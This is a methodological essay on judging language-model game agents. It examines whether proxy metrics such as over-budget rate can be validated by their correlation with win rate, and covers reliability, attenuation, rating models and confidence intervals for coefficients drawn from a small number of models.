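# Validating a game-agent metric by its correlation with win rate

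## Proxy metrics and the argument from correlation

Researchers often test language models by having them play games such as chess, Pokémon battles, tower defence and StarCraft II, and usually report a win rate. Many groups also propose a second metric, such as how often the model overspends its budget, as a measure of some ability that contributes to winning. To support this claim, they plot the metric against win rate, with one dot per model, and report how closely the dots follow a straight line. How much this argument from correlation proves depends on premises that researchers usually leave unstated.

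### Game agents and win rate

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot play StarCraft II on its own. Somebody has to write code that describes the game state in text, records earlier turns and converts the model's reply into a legal command. A game agent consists of the model and a harness, which is everything else in the agent: the prompts, the memory, the tools and the interface to the game.

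An agent's win rate depends heavily on the harness around its model. In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a StarCraft II agent from a planner that writes orders in plain English, an executor that turns the orders into commands, and verifiers that check both for mistakes. With the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, the agent won 55% of its games against the game's built-in "VeryHard" opponent. Without the planner and the verifiers, the same model won 1.67%. A win rate therefore measures the whole agent, although papers usually print it next to the model's name.

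Win rate is the share of its games that an agent wins against a stated set of opponents:

$$\mathrm{WR} = \frac{N_{\text{wins}}}{N_{\text{games}}} \times 100\%$$

Win rate is a simple fraction, but its meaning depends on what counts as a win and who the opponent is. Chess has draws, so *LLM CHESS* (2025) uses a score that takes half the difference between wins and losses, divides it by the number of games and adds 0.5, which makes a draw count as half a win. Some games have no opposing player. In *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 118 arcade-style games, an agent "wins" when it completes the level. When there is an opponent, a win rate means little unless the opponent is specified, because winning 55% of games against "VeryHard" is a different achievement from winning 55% against a beginner.

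Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, call the outcome of a game the most straightforward evidence of how well a model plays. They find that a wide range of studies use win rate as a primary metric, but they consider win rate alone "far from sufficient".

### Why researchers want other numbers

One problem is that each game yields little information. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DSGBench*, a benchmark of six strategy games, report that the average game of Stratego takes 1,270 rounds of interaction, but its result, a win or a loss, is only one bit. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026), a study of how to train agents for the empire-building game Freeciv, describes the same problem in training, where feedback is sparse and delayed, and the agent has to work out which of its many decisions led to it.

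Long games also take a lot of time to run. Tang and colleagues estimate that the StarCraft II part of their benchmark, with ten matches per scenario, takes 90 hours with GPT-4o and 180 hours with Llama-3.1-70B when the games run one after another. *CivBench* (2026), which has agents play Civilization VI, reports eight games each for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, six for Gemini 3.1 Pro and one for Kimi K2.5. Those 23 games produced three victories, and *CivBench* labels the outcomes as descriptive only and too few for comparing models. Hard games create a further problem, because agents that never win all get the same score. All nine models that Li and colleagues compared won 0% of their attempts at Boulderdash, a puzzle game with falling rocks, so their win rates don't show which models were nearly competent and which were hopeless.

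A win rate also doesn't show how the agent played. Two agents may both win 40% of their games, with one losing the rest because it keeps running out of money and the other because it never takes its opponent's actions into account. A developer needs to know the cause to fix either agent.

So researchers turn to proxy metrics. A proxy metric is a measure computed from play and offered as an indicator of an ability or an outcome that it does not record directly. The measure against which researchers check it is the criterion, and in this field the criterion is usually win rate. Proxies are easy to invent. *Large Language Models as Pokémon Battle Agents* (2025) lists the percentage of moves that exploit a type advantage (water against fire, say) right beside win rate, along with the average number of turns a victory takes. Four examples from StarCraft II show the general form:

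| Metric | Formula | What its designers take it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of resource utilisation (Tang and colleagues) | resources spent ÷ resources collected | strategic planning |
| Effective actions per minute (Tang and colleagues) | effective actions ÷ minutes of game time | real-time decision-making |
| Supply block ratio (Shen and colleagues) | time spent at the supply cap ÷ total game time | managing resources and keeping up production (lower is better) |
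| Valid action ratio (Shen and colleagues) | executable decisions ÷ decisions attempted | grasp of the rules and the situation |

(The supply cap limits how many units a player may have. A player who forgets to raise it cannot build an army.)

These metrics are attractive mainly because each draws on many moments within a single game. But the measurements in the left-hand column differ greatly from the abilities in the right-hand column. Spending what you collect, for example, is not the same as strategic planning. The same name can also refer to different metrics. Shen and colleagues also have a "resource utilization ratio", but theirs divides total spending by the length of the game. An agent that gathers a hundred minerals in half an hour and spends them all gets a perfect score on the table's version and a very low score on theirs.

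The proxies also don't always rise with win rate. Issuing valid commands presumably helps an agent win, but a valid command can still be a bad move. Against the built-in "Harder" opponent, the agent of Shen and colleagues issued valid commands 48% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B and won 55% of its games. With Qwen3-8B, it issued valid commands 73% of the time but won 45% of its games. With DeepSeek-V3, it reached 89% valid commands and won 73%.

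Tang and colleagues justify the right-hand column by appealing to expert knowledge of how each game works. The other common justification is a correlation with the criterion.

### Pearson's r, worked by hand

The Pearson correlation, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely paired values follow a straight line. Suppose there are *n* models, and model *i* has the value $x_i$ on the metric and the win rate $y_i$. With $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the two averages,

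$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

In an invented example with four models, the metric is the percentage of plans that go over budget. It averages 15% across the models, and their win rate averages 50%.

| Model | Over budget (%) | Win rate (%) | Distance from average, metric | Distance from average, win rate | Product |
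|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 80 | −15 | +30 | −450 |
| B | 10 | 40 | −5 | −10 | +50 |
| C | 20 | 60 | +5 | +10 | +50 |
| D | 30 | 20 | +15 | −30 | −450 |

The products add up to −800. The squared distances add up to 500 for the metric and 2,000 for win rate, and the square root of 500 × 2,000 is 1,000, so *r* = −800 / 1,000 = −0.80. Models A and D move the coefficient towards −1 because the one that spends little wins often and the one that spends heavily loses often. Models B and C move it away from −1. If their win rates were swapped, the four points would lie exactly on a falling line and *r* would be −1.

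The correlation coefficient does not measure how steep the line is. If the four win rates were 53, 49, 51 and 47, the coefficient would still be −0.80, although overspending would go with a drop of six points in win rate instead of sixty. The formula also leaves out the number of games each model played, so Model A counts once whether it played ten games or ten thousand. A study of four models has only four data points, however many games it includes, and a coefficient from so few can easily land far from the value that a larger set of models would give.

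The square of *r*, 0.64 here, is the share of the variation in win rate that a straight line through the dots accounts for.

### The running example: AdvGameBench

In *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue from an unusually strong correlation and publish most of the numbers behind their analysis. They tested twelve models, all since superseded, on AdvGameBench, their benchmark of three games. In the tower defence game, one side buys soldiers and places them on a grid, while the other buys the demons that march across it. In the card game, each side buys up to seven characters, which then fight automatically. In the turn-based game, each side picks skills for three characters within a budget.

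In all three, the model reads the rules and submits a plan, a simulator plays the plan out, and the model is told whether it won. It may then revise the plan for the next round. Every model faced the same three opponents, ChatGPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which were also among the twelve models tested.

Win rate in AdvGameBench is the share of matches won, and a plan that breaks a rule forfeits the match at once. Yuan and colleagues set several process metrics beside it:

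- The over-correction risk rate is how often a model submits a new plan after negative feedback on the last one.
- The correction success rate is how often a revision removes a rule violation or turns a loss into a win.
- The over-budget rate is how often a model proposes a plan that costs more than it is allowed to spend.
- The improvement slope is how fast a model's results get better or worse over repeated rounds.

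The name of the first metric, "over-correction risk", implies that a model was wrong to change its approach after a loss, but the metric counts every such change, whether or not it was a good idea.

These are the averages over the three games, in order of win rate:

| Model | Win rate (%) | Over-correction risk rate (%) | Correction success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-o3-mini | 74.7 | 24.5 | 78.6 |
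| ChatGPT-o3 | 74.2 | 40.0 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.7 | 48.4 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.5 | 65.7 | 63.0 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 58.6 | 70.4 | 52.6 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 52.5 | 77.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT-4.1 | 51.7 | 79.4 | 56.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 46.9 | 80.0 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.1 | 78.4 | 35.2 |
| Gemini-2-Flash | 34.4 | 76.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen-Max | 30.5 | 48.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen-Plus | 25.6 | 81.6 | 24.3 |

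The over-budget rates appear in a chart, and the text gives figures for four models. The two o3 models never went over budget. Qwen-Plus did so in about half its turns and Qwen-Max in 45% of them. Since these are also the top two and the bottom two by win rate, a strong correlation is no surprise, and Yuan and colleagues report *r* = −0.95 between over-budget rate and win rate. By the squaring rule, a straight line accounts for about 90% of the differences in win rate among the twelve models. (Part of this is there by definition, because a plan over budget breaks a rule and so forfeits the match.)

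Their other coefficients are much weaker. The table below gives them with their *p*-values, where *p* is the chance of a coefficient at least this large if the two measures were unrelated. The last column gives the result of applying the formula to the twelve rows above.

| Pair | Reported *r* | Reported *p* | *r* from the twelve averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-budget rate and win rate | −0.95 | below 0.001 | rates only in a chart |
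| Over-correction risk and win rate | −0.47 | 0.13 | −0.63 |
| Over-correction risk and correction success | −0.51 or −0.34 | 0.093 or 0.28 | −0.51 |
| Over-correction risk and improvement slope | −0.34 | 0.28 | slopes not in the table |
| Over-correction risk and over-budget rate | +0.43 | 0.17 | rates only in a chart |
| Correction success and win rate | none | none | +0.96 |

The paper reports several figures inconsistently. The coefficient between over-correction risk and correction success is −0.51 in the abstract and the discussion but −0.34 in the results. The −0.34 looks like a copying error, because the coefficient for improvement slope has the same value and the same *p*. The abstract counts 4,320 rounds of play and the discussion 4,752. ChatGPT-o3-mini has an over-correction risk of 24.5% in the table and 49.3% in the text. These discrepancies don't directly affect the −0.95, but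 they are a reason not to put much weight on the second decimal place of any figure in the paper.

Correction success, in the last row, follows win rate about as closely as the over-budget rate does across the same twelve models, though Yuan and colleagues do not report its coefficient. The over-budget rate's correlation of −0.95 therefore does not by itself single out budgeting as the key to winning.

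### The argument in four premises

Yuan and colleagues conclude from the −0.95 that the over-budget rate is "a meaningful process-level indicator", one that shows how well a model turns an abstract limit into consistent decisions. In their discussion they go a step further and call budget fidelity "a leading indicator of success". Written out in full, the reasoning behind conclusions of this sort goes:

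1. Win rate measures the ability of interest, for example planning with limited resources.
2. Across the models tested, the metric correlates with win rate.
3. So the metric measures that ability.
4. So the metric can replace win rate, or judge new models that have not played enough games to have a reliable one.

Premises 3 and 4 are also conclusions, but each serves as a premise for whatever a reader does next. Yuan and colleagues do not assert every premise on the list, since they report win rates throughout and never suggest dropping them. The fourth premise mostly tempts people who adopt the metric later, because counting budget violations is quicker than running a long tournament.

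Much of this argument is reasonable. If overspending is a symptom of poor planning, and planning wins games, then models that overspend should lose more often. If a researcher looks for that pattern and does not find it, something in the reasoning is wrong. Checks like this do sometimes fail. *Age of LLM* (2026), a benchmark of one-on-one strategy games with fifteen models, correlated three measures with points per match: deliberation time (+0.19), the number of tokens (pieces of text) per turn (−0.24) and the rate of illegal actions (−0.35). None of these correlations was distinguishable from chance, and *Age of LLM* concludes that deliberation does not predict winning. It still names the illegal-action rate as the metric to trust most, but because the rate does not depend on which company serves the model.

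The weak joint is between the second premise and the third. Correlation does not pass along a chain. Let *a* be the correlation between the ability and win rate, and *b* the correlation between win rate and the metric. All that follows about the correlation between the ability and the metric is that it lies in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If *a* and *b* are both 0.7, which many researchers would be happy to report, the range runs from −0.02 to 1, so the metric might have nothing to do with the ability. A stronger coefficient narrows the range considerably. With *b* at 0.95 (reversing the over-budget rate so that higher means thriftier) and *a* still at 0.7, it runs from 0.44 to 0.89. The −0.95 would therefore be good evidence that the metric is related to planning, provided that it holds beyond these twelve models and that win rate does correlate with planning at about 0.7.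 But *a* cannot be calculated from the metric. It comes from the first premise, which the argument assumes and the correlation cannot test.

### When a low correlation counts in a metric's favour

Li and colleagues, by contrast, count low correlations in favour of their measures. One of their proxies is the meaningful step ratio, the share of an agent's actions that change the score or something visible in the game, not counting moves that cancel each other out, such as a step left straight after a step right. They tested whether this and their other measures were redundant, which they took to mean a correlation coefficient above 0.8 in absolute value. Over 2,250 episodes (an episode is one attempt at one level), winning correlated at +0.21 with the meaningful step ratio, at −0.28 with the number of steps and at −0.18 with the distance travelled. The highest coefficient between any two measures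 was 0.62, for steps and distance. Li and colleagues concluded that the measures capture different aspects of play and are therefore worth combining in an overall score.

This argument has two problems. The overall score averages win rate, the meaningful step ratio, the number of steps and the reward collected, but the correlation analysis uses distance in place of reward, so it leaves out the component one would most expect to duplicate winning. Also, a low correlation with winning doesn't show that a metric contains any information. A column of random numbers would have a correlation of about zero and would do better on the redundancy test than any metric in the study.

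The −0.28 correlation in GVGAI-LLM does not contradict the −0.95 in AdvGameBench, because each AdvGameBench data point is a model's average over hundreds of rounds, while each GVGAI-LLM data point is a single attempt. Luck affects single attempts more than averages, and the GVGAI-LLM data also mixes easy and hard games. The same metric could have a weak correlation across attempts and a strong one across models.

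The two cases do show how flexible the appeal to correlation can be, since a high coefficient can be cited as proof that a metric is valid and a low one as proof that it is original. Yuan and colleagues come close to making both claims about one number when they present the −0.95 as evidence that the over-budget rate "goes beyond outcome accuracy". The rate may do so by telling a developer what went wrong, but it follows win rate so closely that it adds almost nothing to a ranking of these twelve models.

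Researchers can fix this by stating which result they expect, and why, before they compute anything. Someone who wants an easier-to-measure stand-in for win rate should predict a strong correlation and treat a weak one as failure. Someone who wants to measure budget discipline as a trait separate from general playing strength should predict a moderate correlation with win rate and a strong one with another test of budgeting, such as a shopping task with no opponent. For that second aim, the correlation of −0.95 with win rate would have been too strong.

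## What win rate measures, and how reliably

The first premise is that win rate measures the ability of interest. This can be false if win rate reflects something besides that ability, or if it depends too much on luck.

### Matches, chips and opponents

Even in a two-player game, there can be more than one way to count wins. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play two-player poker on a public platform of the same name. Each pair played 20,000 hands in matches of 100 hands, and each sequence of deals was played twice with the seats swapped so that both sides got the same cards. Grok 4 finished third in chips, with a profit of 27 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets in each hand). It beat GPT-5 mini in 90% of their matches, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its high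 profit came from large margins in a few favourable pairings.

An agent that loses six matches by 10 chips each and wins four by 100 chips each ends up 340 chips ahead with a win rate of 40%. Whether it played well depends on its objective, and the prompt in this experiment instructed the models to maximise expected value, which means average chips, not the share of matches won. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues call both measures "win rate", but a metric of bluffing skill could easily correlate with one and not the other. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of agents that learned a card game by playing one another, one agent similarly drops seven places, to ninth, when agents are ranked by matches won instead of games won.

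The choice of opponents matters at least as much. GPT-5 mini came last in the poker tournament by a wide margin, losing 95 big blinds per 100 hands, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. In a benchmark with only those two as fixed opponents, GPT-5 mini would have had a win rate of about 60%.

*Alpha-Kitten* compares how its twenty best agents ranked against other trained agents with how they ranked against two language models. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings (Pearson's *r* computed on ranks) was −0.12, so success against one group did not predict success against the other. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, found a milder dependence on opponents when they trained one of their networks further on battles against recent versions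 of itself. The network became much better at beating its earlier self but improved only inconsistently against people. Neither study ranks language models against each other, but the problem is not specific to trained networks.

A win rate is easier to interpret when the opponents come from a known population. Pokémon Showdown, the website where Grigsby and colleagues tested their agents, publishes GXE, an estimate of a player's chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent on the site. The best human players score between 74% and 90%, so an agent at 75% is within their range even though it loses a quarter of its games.

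AdvGameBench has no such population, only three fixed opponents, which finished fifth, sixth and ninth of the twelve. Its average win rates also obscure large differences between the games. LLaMA-3-70B averaged 46.9%, but it came tenth in tower defence, with 33.3%, and fourth in the turn-based game, with 65.0%.

### Roles and harnesses

Many games give players different roles. In Werewolf, two hidden werewolves try to eliminate six villagers, who try to identify the werewolves and vote them out. To measure how fair the rules were, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had one model, Gemini 3 Pro, play all eight seats in 500 games, and the villagers won 73% of them. Two copies of that model, one always a villager and the other always a werewolf, would therefore have had win rates of 73% and 27% despite having the same ability. Changes to the rules brought the villagers' win rate down to 57%, which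 is closer to even.

To solve this, they compute a separate win rate for each model in each role and compare models only within a role. To combine the roles into one rating, they set up an artificial game with three players. One picks a role, and the other two each pick a model. The model-pickers each want the higher win rate in that role, while the role-picker wants the widest gap between the two win rates. Solving this game gives more weight to the roles that separate the models. The breakdown by role shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did poorly as the seer, a villager who secretly learns other players' identities and has to convince the rest. But over 31,472 games, ordinary ratings put the eight models in the same overall order. Roles distort win rates most when an agent has played few games or has played one role too often.

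Moving first is also a role that can affect win rate. In Dark Hex, a connection game with a hidden board, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games, according to Kaggle data cited in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Researchers can deal with this by having the agents in each pair play both roles, as Yuan and colleagues did in AdvGameBench.

The harness is harder to balance out, because there is no natural set of harnesses to average over. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of six games, gave models the same rule-changing puzzles as text alone and then as text with a picture. With the picture, Llama 3.2 90B fell from 44% to 22% and from first place to third, GPT-4o fell from 34% to 19%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell only from 32% to 31%. Because a change of harness can affect models by different amounts, a correlation across models under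 one harness may not hold under another. Plomecka and colleagues, who extended Game Arena to 39 models and ten games, treat a model with a changed harness as a new entrant. When they updated their harness, they had eight models play again, for a total of 34,725 games.

### What ratings repair

Many benchmarks replace win rate with a rating. The Bradley–Terry model gives each agent *i* a strength $\gamma_i$ and assumes that the chance of *i* beating *j* is

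$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}, \qquad R_i = 400 \log_{10} \gamma_i$$

The second form is the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent wins 64% of the time. A computer searches for the ratings that best fit the game results.

Ratings allow agents to be compared even when they have not all played the same opponents, because an agent that wins half its games against strong opponents gets a higher rating than one that wins half against weak opponents. Plomecka and colleagues use this to save money. Their scheduler gave pairs within 40 rating points of each other 96% of the maximum number of games and pairs more than 500 points apart only 16%, which reduced the total number of games by 62%. When every pair has played equally often, however, Bradley–Terry ratings put the agents in the same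 order as plain win rates, and only the spacing between them changes.

A rating still assumes that each agent has a single strength. In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply, so if A beats B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69% of the time. But suppose that C beats A 60% of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. As *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) points out, a single scale cannot represent such a cycle. All three agents win half their games and get the same rating, so the model predicts a 50% chance in every pairing, when the stronger agent in each actually wins 60% of the time. A proxy metric also gives each agent one number, so it cannot represent a cycle either.

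It is not clear how common cycles are among language models. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) reports them in board games, based on best-of-three pairings, but luck alone produces many cycles in samples that small. If three equally good agents each play one another and every pairing has a winner, two of the eight equally likely sets of results are cycles. The Werewolf data show the same effect. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found an average of about two cycles in samples of 1,000 games, but none in the full set of 31,472.

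A single scale doesn't explain every result, though. Among the top twenty agents in *Alpha-Kitten*, the lower-rated agent clearly won the head-to-head in 26 of 190 pairs, and chance would account for about five of these at most. Agents with nearly equal ratings can also have opposite strengths. Plomecka and colleagues rated Claude Opus 5 at 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 243 in their first release. Opus won their head-to-head in every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker (118 matches to 82) and at bargaining. A planning metric and a bluffing metric would rank these two in opposite orders, and the overall rating could not show that either metric was right.

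Ratings also reflect any imbalance in the data. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp et al., 2025), the work behind the Werewolf method, simulated developers who kept submitting the model with the highest Elo rating. The models specialised in whichever skill the test questions over-represented. By the same logic, adding three near-copies of one opponent to a tournament makes beating that opponent count for more in the ratings, even though no agent has changed.

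### How much of a win rate is luck

Suppose an agent's true chance of winning is *p*, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A single result then lies $1-p$ above its average with probability *p*, and *p* below it with probability $1-p$, so its variance (the average squared distance from the average) is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Over *N* independent games the variances add up to $Np(1-p)$. A win rate divides the number of wins by *N*, which divides the variance by $N^2$:

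$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

If an agent's true win rate is 50%, its observed win rate over ten games has a standard error of about 16 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 10). An observed win rate of 70% would therefore not be unusual. Over eight games, the most that *CivBench* reports for any model, the standard error is about 18 points.

Whether 16 points is a lot depends on how much the agents really differ. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences and not chance:

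$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Suppose that true win rates are spread around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points. The true variance is then 225 squared points. With ten games per model, the error variance is 250, so the reliability is 225 / 475 = 0.47, and more than half of the variation in the win-rate column is luck. (This uses the error at 50% for every model, which overstates it slightly, because the error is smaller for models that nearly always win or lose. Averaging over the models would give 0.50.)

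Playing more games makes win rate more reliable, but closely matched agents need many more games. With 100 games per model, the reliability in this example is 0.90. If the true win rates have a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points, 100 games give a reliability of 0.50, and reaching 0.90 takes 900 games. In the ten-game tournament of Plomecka and colleagues, a poker match of 100 hands cost about $35, so 900 matches would cost over $30,000. This problem affects comparisons of the latest models from the leading companies, which tend to be close in strength.

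### The ceiling on a correlation

An unreliable win rate lowers its correlation with everything else. Write the observed win rate as the true win rate plus luck. If the luck has nothing to do with the metric, it adds nothing on average to the top of the formula for *r*, where the products are. But it does widen the spread of the win rates, which is on the bottom. So *r* shrinks. Noise in the metric has the same effect, and the psychologist Charles Spearman combined the two in his attenuation formula of 1904:

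$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of metric} \times \text{reliability of win rate}}$$

A perfect metric would have no noise and a true correlation of 1 with win rate. Its expected correlation with the observed win rate is then the square root of the win rate's reliability. In the 15-point example:

| Games per model | Standard error (points) | Reliability of win rate | Ceiling on *r* |
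|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A researcher who plays ten games per model and finds *r* = 0.6 may therefore have an excellent metric but an unreliable estimate of win rate. The ceiling on the correlation holds only on average, so a coefficient from a dozen models can exceed it by chance. The coefficient can also exceed the ceiling when the metric and the win rate come from the same games, because the same chance events can then affect both.

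AdvGameBench is well off in this respect. Its 4,320 rounds come to 360 for each of the twelve models. The variance of the twelve win rates is about 272 squared points, and the formula above puts the chance part at about 6, for a reliability of 0.98. That is too generous, because the formula assumes independent games. Yuan and colleagues had each model play in series of five rounds, and a model that starts with a bad plan may well lose all five. In the extreme case where all five rounds of a series always end the same way, each model has only 72 independent results instead of 360. The reliability is then 0.89 and the ceiling 0.94. (The poker study handles the same difficulty by treating the 100-hand match, and not the hand, as its unit when it estimates error.)

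The correlation between over-correction risk and win rate was only −0.47. Even on the pessimistic assumption, luck in the win rates can explain very little of the shortfall from −1. Either the over-correction rate is itself noisy, or revising after a loss isn't closely tied to losing.

Spearman's formula can also be rearranged to estimate what *r* would be without noise, by dividing the observed *r* by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This is called the correction for attenuation. With ten games per model and a noise-free metric, that square root is 0.69, so an observed *r* of 0.55 becomes 0.55 / 0.69 = 0.80.

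This correction is easy to abuse. It would turn an observed 0.75 into 1.09, which is impossible for a correlation. The reliability is usually an estimate too, and a poor one when there are few models. An estimate of 0.60 would raise the 0.55 to 0.71, and an estimate of 0.30 would raise it to 1.00. The correction also increases the margin of error in proportion to the coefficient, so a result that could have been due to chance before the correction could still be due to chance afterwards. If the same chance events affect both the metric and the win rate, the observed *r* may already be too high, and the correction pushes it higher. Researchers can reasonably report a corrected coefficient beside the raw one, with the reliabilities and how they were obtained, but reporting it alone makes a small study look like a large one.

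Reliability describes only how little luck affects the win rate. A win rate from a million games against the same three opponents would be almost perfectly reliable, but it would still measure only how often the agent beats those three.

### When nearly every agent loses

The calculation above assumed win rates around 50%. In hard games they pile up at zero. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, tested whether four agents that write themselves notes after each game get better with practice. The games were Four in a Row, Othello on a small board, and CircleCat, in which the player builds walls to trap a cat before it escapes. These are the win rates in the first ten games and in a later block of ten (games 66 to 75 for the agents):

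| Player | Four in a Row | Othello | CircleCat |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| EvoTest | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| EvolveR | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 10% → 0% |
| ReasoningBank | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Median human | 0% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 20% → 20% |

Of the 24 win rates for agents, 22 are zero and the other two each represent a single win. In the Othello column, the correlation between any metric and win rate is undefined, because all the win rates are the same and the formula for *r* gives zero divided by zero.

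A single win among all the agents is barely more useful than none for estimating the correlation, because *r* then depends entirely on which agent won. Suppose that four agents score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some metric and only one of them has won a game. If the winner is the agent with a 4, *r* is +0.77, but if it is the agent with a 1, *r* is −0.77. Which agent wins is largely luck, since an agent with a true win rate of 5% has a 60% chance of winning none of its ten games. The usual formula for the standard error doesn't reflect this uncertainty. It gives zero when the observed win rate of 0% is used for *p*, as if ten losses had proved that the agent could never win.

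Guo and colleagues call win and loss a "weak and insensitive signal" and rely on other measures, such as how often a player finds a good move in a position where the choice matters. In Othello, ten of the eleven people they tested improved on that measure with practice, while the median win rate stayed at zero. This sensitivity is an advantage of the measure, and it doesn't depend on a correlation with winning, because a search program judges the moves. But because the median win rate didn't change, the win rates in this study can't show how much the improvement helps a player win.

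### A progress score from human games

Paglieri and colleagues found the same floor effect in NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master and in which a winning game can last hundreds of thousands of steps. No language model was close to winning. The game's score is a poor measure of how close a player is to winning, because people win with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million.

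They turned to a large collection of human games instead. For each dungeon level and each experience level (a measure of how strong the character has become), they calculated what share of the people who reached it went on to win. An agent's progress is the higher of the two figures:

$$\text{progress} = \max\big(p_{\text{dungeon}}(d),\; p_{\text{experience}}(x)\big)$$

where *d* and *x* are the highest dungeon level and experience level that the agent reached. The starting levels count as 0% and winning the game as 100%.

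This method avoids correlating the score with win rates that are all zero, because it bases the score's link to winning on human players, who sometimes win. That link may not hold for agents. A person who has reached the tenth dungeon level has usually built up a character that can survive there. An agent could reach the same level by running down every staircase it finds, with a weak character and no prospect of winning. The formula would give it the same credit, because it uses only the higher of the two figures.

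The models of 2024 also scored near zero on this measure. The best of thirteen, o1-preview, averaged 1.57%, and seven had exactly 0.00%, over five games each. Even so, *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which has agents write reusable skills as code, still uses the score as the main measure of human-like progress in NetHack.

Few games have an archive like NetHack's, and without one, a substitute for win rate is hard to validate where it would be most useful. If games are short and agents win a fair share of them, 100 games per model give a reliable win rate, and there is little need for a substitute. When games are long or agents nearly always lose, however, the win rates are too uninformative to validate one. Researchers could weaken the opponent until the win rates spread out, validate the metric there, and then use it against the strong opponent. This works only if whatever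 wins against the weak opponent also wins against the strong one, which they can't check while every agent is still losing.

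## What a coefficient from a few models can show

Yuan and colleagues ran 4,320 rounds of AdvGameBench, but each of their correlations comes from twelve pairs of numbers, one pair per model. The claim is that models with a better score on the metric also win more, so the sample size is the number of models. With a sample of twelve, a coefficient has to reach 0.58 for its *p*-value to fall below 0.05, but if the number of rounds were entered by mistake, 0.03 would be enough.

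### The interval around a coefficient

Suppose that the twelve models are a random draw from a large population of models, in which the metric and the criterion have some true correlation. Another twelve would give a different *r*. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a way to estimate how different. The difficulty is that *r* can't go beyond 1, so a high coefficient has more room to be wrong in one direction than in the other. Fisher's method stretches the scale, adds an equal margin on both sides, and converts the result back:

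$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z_{\pm} = z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}, \qquad r_{\pm} = \frac{e^{2z_{\pm}}-1}{e^{2z_{\pm}}+1}$$

Across twelve models, the correlation between over-correction risk (how often a model changes its plan after negative feedback) and correction success (how often a change helps) is −0.51. The Fisher transformation converts this to a *z* of −0.563. With twelve models, the margin is 1.96 / √9 = 0.653, so *z* runs from −1.216 to 0.091. Converted back, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.84 to +0.09. The data are consistent with both a strong negative relationship and no relationship.

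The next table gives the coefficient that a study needs for *p* below 0.05, and the intervals around two observed coefficients:

| Models | *r* needed for *p* < 0.05 | 95% interval around 0.6 | 95% interval around 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | −0.41 to 0.95 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.18 to 0.92 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.04 to 0.87 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.13 to 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.97 |
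| 50 | 0.28 | 0.39 to 0.75 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

Very strong correlations are the least uncertain when there are few models. The correlation of −0.95 between over-budget rate and win rate has an interval from −0.99 to −0.83, so chance in the choice of the twelve models is unlikely to explain it if the method's assumptions hold. Fisher's method assumes that the models are independent random draws with roughly bell-shaped scores, but nobody picks language models at random. The intervals are therefore best read as the minimum uncertainty a study could have.

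### What a small p-value rejects

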